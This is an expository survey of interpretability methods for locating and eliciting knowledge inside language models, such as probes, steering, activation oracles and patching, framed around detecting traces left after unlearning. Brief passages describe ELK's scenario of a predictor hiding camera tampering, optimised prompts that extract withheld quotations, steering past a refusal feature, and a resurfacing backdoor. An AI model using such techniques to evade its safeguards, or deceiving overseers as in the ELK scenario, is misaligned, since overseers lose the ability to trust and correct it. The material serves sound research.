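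The best-known method is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They ran a model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", to which it correctly added "Seattle". Next they ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less likely. Finally they repeated the noisy run many times, each time patching in one state from the clean run. The effect of a state is

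P(Seattle | noisy run with the state restored) − P(Seattle | noisy run)

States with a large effect carry information that the model needs for the answer. In the GPT models studied, MLPs in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name, which suggested that the model looks up the fact there. But a state can carry a fact through a layer that doesn't store it, and Peter Hase and colleagues later found that the layers this method picks out are a poor guide to where editing works best.

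Causal tracing also needs a clean run in which the model answers correctly, so it cannot directly find a fact that the model never produces. Researchers can still study an unlearned model by tracing the fact in the original model and then inspecting the same weights in the unlearned one.

Yihuai Hong and colleagues prepared such a comparison in 2024 using concept vectors, which are output vectors of single MLP neurons (the v_i in Geva and colleagues' sum). They compared each vector with the model's vocabulary and kept those whose highest-scoring words clearly belonged to one concept, such as Harry Potter. They then added noise to each candidate and kept it only if this made the model worse at questions about that concept while it still answered other questions. Anyone can now check whether an unlearning method has changed these vectors. The experimenter must know the concept but not every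 fact about it.

However, one vector is unlikely to hold a whole fact. Shone and Dunlap, in the first part of their study for Anthropic, found that models recall a fact through several paths, so damaging one often leaves others that still work. Individual neurons were still fairly easy to interpret. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. A researcher still has to collect many parts of a trace, but can therefore interpret parts from different layers in much the same way.

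Arora and colleagues show how few neurons can be enough for a narrow task. They scored each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B by how much it contributed to choosing "is" or "are", kept the highest-scoring ones, and replaced all others with their averages. They measured success as

faithfulness = (score with only the chosen neurons − score with none) / (score of the full model − score with none)

A value of 1 means that the chosen neurons account for the model's full performance on the task. About 200 neurons came close to this, and replacing them with their averages almost eliminated the model's preference for the right verb. The team also studied questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This kind of test is well suited to the search for traces. If the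 experimenter steers the model towards California and it outputs Sacramento, she has supplied only the state, so the link to the capital was in the weights.

Larger models may be harder to search. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons a model must keep at each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

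A unit that is active while the model answers need not be causing the answer. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to represent green as a numerical colour code, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked for the code. An intervention may therefore fail only because the answer to the chosen question does not depend on that feature.

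Goel and colleagues then gave the model Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to rank them by how likely they were to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the text that activates each feature most. Adding the later features each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words each one makes more likely improved it to 0.355, though the model still often had to guess.

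### Which activations make a good vector

Difference-of-means vectors work well for some behaviours and badly for others. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the main reason is that the differences between paired examples do not always point the same way. The lengths of these differences matter much less. The useful measure is the average cosine between v and the difference d_i for each pair i, where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A low average means that no single direction captures the behaviour.

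Where in the text researchers read the activations also matters. Ye and colleagues kept the steering method fixed and changed only the source of the vector. They tried to make three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters mention a chosen thing, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. A reply counted only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

| Text from which the vector came | Read at the last token | Averaged over all tokens |
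|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question only | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer only | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Steering vectors had the highest average success rate when they were taken from the moment just before the model would begin its answer, and the lowest when they were taken from text that already showed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly through states in which the model is *about to* do something. When they removed the component linked to these states from vectors built on full exchanges, the success rate fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

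They found the same pattern with tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. Vectors read after "big", just before the model had to produce "small", worked far better than vectors from text that included "small". Averaged over many word pairs, such a vector should represent the relation "opposite of" more than any one answer. If it makes the model give the opposite of a new word, that answer comes from the weights, which is what a search for dormant knowledge needs to show. A vector read just before the model says "Paris" could itself supply the answer.

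States at this point also contain much that is unrelated to the target, such as the topic of the last question. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract the state the model reaches when given the same final question and half-finished answer without the instruction and examples. With vectors made by averaging, this raised success in Gemma-2-9B from 0.601 for an ordinary contrast to 0.863, and it also helped in the other two models. These are the best scores over many combinations of layer and strength, so an experimenter who has to fix the settings in advance should expect lower scores.

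The formula for adding the vector has barely changed, but researchers now use filtered datasets instead of single pairs of prompts and choose the source more carefully. They can also steer without contrasting prompts by using SAE features or neurons.

### Why too strong a push produces nonsense

Before most steps, a transformer rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard length. Suppose that the experimenter adds a vector at right angles to h and c times as long. After rescaling, the original content shrinks to

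1/√(1 + c²)

of its former size. At c = 0.5, 89% remains, and at c = 1.25 it is 62%. At c = 10 only 10% remains, and the later layers receive almost the same vector whatever the prompt was. They have lost most of the information about the question and about the sentence so far, and they are also working on a state unlike any they met in training. Each badly chosen word then becomes part of the text that the model continues, which is how a reply can end up repeating itself.

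If the push is too weak, later layers absorb it and the reply doesn't change. Mack and Turner found that most of their examples had a "Goldilocks" strength in between, at which the replies were both fluent and different. When the *ARENA4.0 Capstone* project repeated their method on Llama-3.2-1B, a rough measure of quality peaked at a strength of R = 0.7 and dropped sharply on either side, and the model produced nonsense at higher values. The right strength varies with the model, the layer and the vector, so experimenters usually try several. The *Neuron Persona Library* starts at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual-stream vector and lowers the strength if the reply is incoherent.

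Even a coherent reply may not be reproducible. Under strong steering in that project, about a third of replies changed when the only difference was which other prompts the computer processed at the same time. A single striking answer from a strongly steered model is therefore weak evidence, and an experimenter should at least check that it can be reproduced.

Milder pushes have side effects too. Duan measured how consistently a feature changes the output from one context to another, and how many unrelated features it disturbs in later layers. For a small push, the change in a later feature j is approximately

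Δu_j ≈ α(g_j·d_f),

where g_j is the direction to which feature j is most sensitive. A steering direction that overlaps with many such directions disturbs many features at once, just as overlapping keys produced cross-talk in the linear memory.

Duan tested 300 features in each of four models and could partly predict the side effects of steering in advance from properties such as how crowded a feature's direction is. No single property was the best predictor everywhere. New features that Duan selected by their predicted behaviour were less disruptive in both GPT-2-small and Llama-3.1-8B, but more consistent only in GPT-2-small.

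Steering can also make a model answer incorrectly even when it can produce the right answer. One of Mack and Turner's vectors made a model interpret every question as being about the game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended fish, which does not work. Without the vector, the same model correctly recommended bones when asked about wolves in Minecraft.

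## How can knowledge be read from inside a model without its saying it?

Steering changes what a model does, so its result is always something the model outputs. A reader is a method for working out what the activations from a run contain, regardless of what the model outputs.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem that many methods for reading a model's knowledge are meant to solve. In its example, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage, so in a sense it knows about the tampering, but people watching the screen can't see it. The problem is how to train the model to report such facts.

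The obvious approach is to train an extra network, called a reporter, to answer questions using the predictor's internal state, on cases where people know the answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses the example of a diamond in a guarded room to explain why this may fail. One possible reporter, the direct translator, answers according to what the predictor represents. Another, the human simulator, answers according to what a person watching the camera footage would believe. While the camera works, both give the same answers, so training does not favor the translator. If a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera to show it in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the simulator answers that it is safe.

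The center invited solutions in early 2022 and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes, but a proposal could win one by overcoming the counterexamples known at the time. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator gives the same answers whenever the footage is the same. However, a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to generate a different story that fits the footage each time.

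When searching for a lost fact, the researcher often already knows the answer and only wants to find out whether the model stores it. This makes it easier to check the output of the tool that reads the model's internals, but she can also build the answer into that tool by accident.

### Linear probes

The simplest reader is a linear probe. A researcher runs the model on many statements, labels each one true or false, and fits a direction θ and a constant b so that

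p = σ(θ·h + b)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here h is the activation and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The direction θ resembles a steering vector, except that the researcher measures how much of it is present instead of adding more.

The probe is a small trained network, and it may learn the task from its labels instead of reading the answer from the model. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control task to check for this. They gave each word a random label and trained a probe to predict the labels from the model's activations. The model can't have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang therefore judged a probe by its *selectivity*, its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes tended to be more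 selective than probes with extra layers.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to name a country's capital from the activation at the country's name. The activation identifies France and the labels pair France with Paris, so the probe can learn the link from them even if the model never did. She can avoid this by training the probe on true and false statements about some countries and testing it on others. If the probe separates "Paris is the capital of France" from "Lyon is the capital of France" without being trained on any label for France, the labels did not supply the fact. The model still may not use this information when it answers. To find out, she would have to change the activation along θ and see whether the answer changes.

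### Searching for truth without labels

Labels are a problem when nobody knows the answers. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activation for each text and subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts or all the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. The probe then gives the two texts the probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

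[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. The contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13.

On ten datasets, CCS reached an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result matters most for dormant knowledge, because the correct answer remained readable while the model's output got worse. However, the loss doesn't determine which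 end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which requires some known answers.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a low loss doesn't mean a probe tracks truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe that sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't, has a loss of exactly zero. Their proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so they also tested CCS on prompts about film reviews, adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each. Its accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%), and many runs separated the two words perfectly instead.

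In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and CCS predicted Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what it represents someone else as believing. This is close to the human simulator problem.

One approach is to remove the distracting property first. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that CCS already removes the most prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one need not be truth. It proposes grouping similar pairs of activations and normalising each group separately. Another approach is to train a probe on labelled easy questions and hope that it also works on hard ones.

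Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), a group that included researchers at Anthropic, stress-tested both kinds of method. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* argues that earlier tests were too easy in three ways: truth was the most prominent property in the data, true and false examples were equally common, and every question had an answer. The group built datasets without these advantages. One contained politicians' statements, which a method had to sort by either accuracy or political leaning, depending on the prompt. Most methods did well when prompted for political leaning and badly when prompted for accuracy. Another had only harmless computer commands in its training set, although the test was to pick out malicious ones. A third mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements, to which a good method should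 assign low confidence.

No method consistently did well. Combining several unsupervised probes sometimes helped, as did mixing unsupervised training with labelled easy questions, but neither solved the problem. These failures matter a great deal to anyone trying to find out what a model knows without already knowing it, but less to a researcher looking for a particular fact, since she can label her examples.

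### Turning activations into words

A probe detects only what it was built to detect. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, is more open-ended. It takes a vector from an earlier layer, scores every possible next token the way the model does after its last layer, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. In the linear memory, this corresponds to reading the hidden product.

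The logit lens involves no new training, so it can't have learned the link between France and Paris from a researcher's labels. But earlier layers may not store information in the format the output uses, so a low score for "Paris" may only reflect that difference. A variant called the tuned lens trains a small translation for each layer to reduce this problem. Neither lens can produce much more than a list of tokens.

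Researchers can also read a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. They look at which features are active and at the texts that usually activate them, rather than setting a feature to a chosen value. This can pick up ideas that no single word expresses. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that the features leave unpredictable gaps and that someone still has to interpret them. The interpretation can be wrong, as it was for the "green" feature that turned out to stand for a colour code.

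*Patchscopes*, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to interpret activations. The researcher copies an activation from one run into a second run, where the model completes a prompt designed to draw out a description, such as "The name of the city is". This requires no training if both runs use the same model. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the last step.

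### Models trained to describe activations

In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced *LatentQA*, the task of answering ordinary questions about a model's activations. They recorded a model's activations in conversations where they had told it, for example, to talk like a pirate. They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from those activations.

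*Activation Oracles* are a more general version. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put question marks in the oracle's prompt as placeholders and add one recorded activation v to the oracle's own vector h at each placeholder:

h ← h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding it. This is activation steering, applied to the oracle rather than the model under study. Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on about a million examples of three types: LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions asking for the words that came just before or after the recorded activations.

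An oracle is itself a language model, so it may answer from its own knowledge rather than from the activations it reads. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier readers for this problem, starting with factual questions from previous work, such as which currency a country has. A LatentQA reader based on Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of them correctly from activations, and Patchscopes answered 38%. Given only the text, the same model also answered 64% correctly. With Ministral-8B, the scores were 68% from the text alone, 61% for LatentQA and 27% for Patchscopes.

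A reader could therefore do well by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues, who call this *inversion*, trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from activations and then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When given the activations for all tokens, this method did about as well as LatentQA on most of the questions.

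To separate the two sources of knowledge, the researchers invented people and trained only the model under study on facts about them. The LatentQA reader got 72% of the people's countries right when the countries fitted their names, but 3% when the facts were shuffled so that names gave no clue. It had apparently been guessing from the names. When the facts were invented as well as the people, both readers scored zero, though this is a harsh test because the right answers were unfamiliar to the readers.

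Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, so that the reader had learned about the people and the model under study had not. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but LatentQA gave the "right" answer 12% to 45% of the time and Patchscopes 24% to 50%, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each type of fact had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes gets several attempts at each. But a reader that supplies facts the model under study never learned is clearly inserting content.

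Karvonen and colleagues used a similar test with shuffled facts. They trained an oracle on activations from the original model, then gave it activations from a copy that had learned about 100 invented people. The copy's prompt contained only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". When asked for details such as that person's favourite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, although versions of it with less training did about equally well.

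The oracle had never learned these facts, and the names gave no clue to them, so correct answers beyond the level of guessing must have come from the activations. That level is uncertain, because a trained oracle may guess "pizza" more readily than an untrained model. A never-trained control would measure it directly by giving the oracle activations from the original model, which was not trained on any facts about Maria Silva.

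### How reliable are the latest readers?

Oracles tend to answer even when they have little evidence, and many of their answers are vague. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both problems in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They split a model's written reasoning in two and trained the oracle to answer questions about the second part from activations recorded during the first. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part alone, which makes inversion less useful. With this and three smaller changes, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

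At first, the new questions led the oracle to invent more details, because it made more specific claims. The later changes raised its score for avoiding invented details from 68.8% to 84.6%. Asking the same question several times and keeping only the answers that agree also helps, although an oracle could repeat the same mistake. In a test where the oracle had to name a word that a model was hiding, 46.6% of single answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

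The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, does not need questions with known answers. One model turns an activation h into a text z, and a second model, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to minimise the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

A description that leaves out something important should make the original activation harder to rebuild. The trained pairs of models, one writing descriptions and the other rebuilding activations from them, recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. When Claude Opus 4.6 had read the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", the description already mentioned "rabbit" as a likely rhyme. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The steering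 worked about half the time, with the model ending the next line in "mouse" or "house". Such an edit tests whether the content of a description is connected to what the model does next, which agreement between repeated answers can't show.

However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA normally begins by learning from another model's summaries of the text, but the experimenters replaced these with deliberately false ones. After full training, this NLA recovered 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for a normal one. Yet 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible, and even for the normal NLA, only 7.6% of claims were plausible. Both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may be enough to rebuild most of the activation.

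Anthropic's much larger NLA did better. Its claims about a text's theme were plausible 64% of the time, but its claims about details were plausible only 24% of the time. A lost fact is usually a detail, such as a name or a date, so a single NLA description is weak evidence that a model stores the fact.

### Reading a silent trace

All these methods read activations, so they cannot detect a trace that plays no part in processing the current input. The trained models, for example, answered more than 80% of direct questions about the invented people, yet the oracles for the open models recovered only about 14% of the facts from the name alone. The oracles may have missed information that was in the activations, or a model that has read only "My name is Maria Silva" may not yet have retrieved her favourite board game. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not encode these facts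 robustly, because the same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the questions.

Some effects of training are active on almost any input. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between an original model's activations and a retrained copy's on the same harmless prompt. The oracle could tell that the copy had been trained on risky financial advice, although the prompt had nothing to do with money. A general change like this is easier to find than a single fact, which may affect the activations only when its subject comes up.

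Methods for reading activations can also miss active content if they use too few tokens. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50. A null result from one token is therefore weak evidence that the content is absent, since the trace may be active and still be missed.

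If ordinary questions fail to activate a trace, the researcher must activate it another way before reading it, as with the forced key in the linear memory. Reading can detect even a trace too weak to produce an answer, because the fact doesn't have to be the strongest candidate for the output. But the forced state must represent only the cue. Otherwise, even a perfectly accurate reading may contain an answer that the researcher put in herself.

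## How can revealed content be told from content the intervention put there?

In the linear memory, adding v₁ produced Paris even from a network that had never stored the fact. Inserted content can be mistaken for stored knowledge on a much larger scale in language models, because a single vector can make a model write out a long text it never saw in training.

### How much text one vector can carry

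In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) froze the model's weights and optimised a separate vector for each target sentence. They used the smallest GPT-2, whose residual stream holds 768 numbers. With the vector in a middle layer, the model reproduced sequences of up to 128 tokens almost perfectly.

Subramani and colleagues hypothesised that the information needed to produce a sentence is "already encoded within the model". In support, their method recovered sentences from books better than the same sentences with the words shuffled, and it recovered random tokens worst of all. This shows that the vectors relied on the model's knowledge of English, but not that the model had stored any particular sentence. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a text of 128 words takes up 896 bytes as plain characters, while the vector takes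 up 1,536, so the vector had room for the whole text.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how far this can go. They put one adjustable vector in front of a frozen model's input and optimised it separately for each text. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly, each time given the correct tokens before it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

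| Text | Longest text reproduced | Information supplied by the vector (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Old books, probably in the training data | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction published after the model's release | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The last column shows how much the vector reduces the number of bits needed to specify the text. A token to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and a token it is certain of takes none. Ordinary prose takes fewer bits per token than random words, so a vector that can hold a roughly fixed number of bits can hold more tokens of prose. This also explains why the GPT-2 vectors worked better on sentences from books than on gibberish, without any of those sentences being stored.

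The fan fiction serves as a control because the model could not have stored it. With an optimised vector, the model still reproduced fan fiction texts as long as those it reproduced from the books. Reproducing a text this way is therefore no evidence that the model has seen it.

### Counting the bits

The same arithmetic can show that an intervention did not supply the answers. Picking the right option in a four-way question takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 100 correct answers specify 200 bits. Suppose an experimenter has 20 vectors, all made without access to the answers, and adds the same one to the model for every question. Choosing among them can add at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits of information about the answers. If the model then gets all 100 questions right, nearly all of the information must have come from the weights or the questions.

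The score does not have to be perfect. If guessing would reach a result with probability p, arranging that result takes about log₂(1/p) bits of information. Guessing gets 50 or more of 100 four-way questions right about once in 15 million attempts, so arranging that score takes about 24 bits, far more than a choice among 20 vectors can provide.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a case where this count applies. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 129 two-option questions, all correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Steering against a single refusal feature raised it to 93%. To raise guesses to that score, the intervention would have to supply about 85 bits of information, but choosing one of ten million features and one of a hundred strengths supplies only about 30. The answers must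 have come from the model, as its perfect score without the added sentence also suggests.

The count doesn't hold if the vector was built from a model that knows the answers, as when someone takes a vector from the original model and adds it to the unlearned copy. Such a vector consists of thousands of numbers, and log₂ 20 covers only the choice among vectors, not their contents. Kuratov and colleagues optimised vectors that carried more than twenty times the 200 bits needed to answer a hundred four-option questions. A vector averaged over many prompts probably carries much less, but the experimenter has to show this.

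It also fails if she picks the best vector separately for each question. A hundred choices among 20 vectors can carry 432 bits, more than enough to specify every answer. Even if each vector only made the model guess again, the chance that at least one of the 20 guesses was right would be 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%.

### The best of many settings

Experimenters usually try several layers and strengths and report the combination that worked best. This can make a useless intervention look mildly successful. Take four layers and four strengths, which gives 16 settings, and suppose that the model only guesses on 100 four-option questions in all of them. Each setting has an expected score of 25, with a standard deviation of

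√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

The highest of 16 independent scores is on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting will score about 33% (25 + 7.7) by chance alone. An improvement from 25% to 33% after such a search is therefore not evidence that the intervention revealed any knowledge.

Using more questions reduces the bias. With 1,000 questions, the best of 16 settings scores about 27% on average. It is better to choose the setting on one half of the questions and report the score on the other half. Neighbouring strengths often produce the same answers, so the settings are not independent and the bias is smaller than the formula gives. Running the same search on a never-trained control measures the bias directly, without assuming that the settings are independent.

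### Prompts shorter than the text they bring out

For long passages there is a related test that uses ordinary tokens instead of vectors. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, define the adversarial compression ratio of a text y as

ACR = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly y)

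A training text counts as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it, even if the prompt is nonsense. The idea is that a prompt containing the whole text, with or without an instruction to repeat it, is at least as long as the text, so a shorter prompt has to rely on something in the weights.

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so Schwarzschild and colleagues search for short prompts with a tool built to break chatbots' safety rules. They start with five random tokens and repeatedly adjust them to make the target text more likely. If the model produces the text, they try again with one token fewer. Otherwise, they try again with five more.

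The controls gave the expected results. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for 100 strings of random tokens, or for sentences from news articles published after the models' training. With the model Pythia-1.4B, it found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. It also found them for some Wikipedia sentences from the training data, mainly ones that appear in many places on the internet.

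The test also works on models that merely withhold an answer. When the researchers instructed a Llama-2 chat model not to give famous quotations, it refused, but a few optimised tokens still elicited the same quotation, about as many as were needed without the instruction. They also trained the small model Phi-1.5 on questions about invented authors and then applied an unlearning method. After 16 unlearning steps, the model could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but a considerable share of them remained compressible.

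A short prompt can produce a long text that the model hasn't memorised. For example, "count from 1 to 1000" produces a very long output because the model can work out the numbers, and Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that such cases are a grey area. Failing to find a prompt shorter than the text is only weak evidence that the text isn't memorised, since the search may have missed one. The test also doesn't work for one-word facts such as "Paris", because no prompt is shorter than one word.

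The ratio also doesn't carry over to steering vectors if each vector counts as one token, because the fan fiction would then have a ratio of 1,568 even though the model had never seen it. A token from a vocabulary of 128,256 can carry at most 17 bits, whereas one optimised vector carried thousands, so an experimenter using vectors has to count bits instead of tokens.

### Patching through a pathway the model does not use

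Patching can work by opening a pathway that the model does not normally use, even though the copied state comes from a real run of the model and so seems safer than an optimised vector. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for a common kind of patch, which copies only the part of the state that lies along one direction v, found by searching for a direction that changes the output.

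Their example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. If we run the network on 5 and copy the part of its hidden state along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into a run on 1, we add (2, 2, 0) to the hidden state (1, 0, 1). It becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The third unit still holds 1, so the patch hasn't found where the network keeps its input, although it appears to have. It took the difference between the two runs from the first unit and passed it to the output through the second.

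Makelov and colleagues call the second unit's direction "dormant". This is a different sense from dormant knowledge, because the second unit stores nothing.

They found the same effect in GPT-2, using sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone. The model has to name that person, and the right answer is "Mary". They searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, once inside an MLP that earlier research had found unimportant for this task and once in the residual stream. Then they measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

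| What they copied | Inside the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The part along the direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the component that the relevant later parts ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passed these checks. The direction in the MLP lost most of its effect when a component that does not affect the output was removed, and copying the MLP's entire state did not help. Patches that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome behaved like the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that this explains why researchers can edit a fact in layers that do not seem to store it.

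In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion, arguing that such directions are simply facts about how a network represents information. They also show that the test can reject a correct answer. In the three-unit network, the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 along only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test makes even the unit that carries the signal look suspicious.

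Wu and colleagues add that the MLP patch changed the model's actual answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of a model often perform the same function together, and that a single part shifting the model's preference by almost half is therefore significant.

The reply shows that removing the ineffective component is not a decisive test. But Makelov and colleagues have stronger evidence. They replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found an even more effective direction in it. A layer with random weights has learned nothing, so if patching it can change the output in the intended way, the same result in the trained layer is not evidence that the layer stores the information. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which all the information at a token has to pass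 through, and checking what a direction does inside the model as well as its effect on the output.

A direction may also track the answer without producing it. Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, asked models from four families to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labeled as true 41% to 89% of the false claims people believed at the time, compared with 3% to 6% normally, and the readings of truth probes shifted accordingly. But removing the probes' directions from the models reduced the effect by only 0% to 13%. A researcher who had only read the probes would have had good reason to think these directions produced the answers.

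### Comparing with a model that never learned the content

Steering and patching can mislead, but a model's ordinary outputs can't replace them as a test. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that outputs cannot settle whether a trace is gone. For any model, they construct a second one that gives the same outputs for every input but also contains all the internal features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output by weights of zero. Any score based on outputs alone, including the distance to a retrained model's outputs, is the same for both. A simple case is an image classifier whose output unit for cats has been deleted, so that it never answers "cat" although its hidden layers are unchanged.

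They therefore measure how well a linear probe can separate the forgotten data from the rest at each hidden layer, both in the unlearned model and in several models retrained without that data. The retrained models set the baseline because a network that has never seen a cat may still represent cats differently from dogs. If the probe does much better on the unlearned model than on the retrained ones, the unlearning method has probably hidden the data. If it does much worse, the method has removed more than retraining would have.

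Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested an image classifier with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger. Knowing only 10% of the images that had taught the network this rule, they edited one layer, and the attack's success rate fell to between 1.5% and 7.8%. Retraining without the known images left it at 76% to 100%. Judged by outputs, the edit worked far better than retraining, but the backdoor returned after one to ten steps of further training. In one version, a single step on 120 clean images and 8 with the trigger was enough to bring it back, while the same step left a clean network's rate near zero.

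The clean network makes this result convincing because it shows that the eight images alone were not enough to teach the rule. A never-trained control like this works for steering as well as for further training. If a steering vector brings out a fact in the unlearned model but not in the control, the difference must come from what the unlearned model learned.

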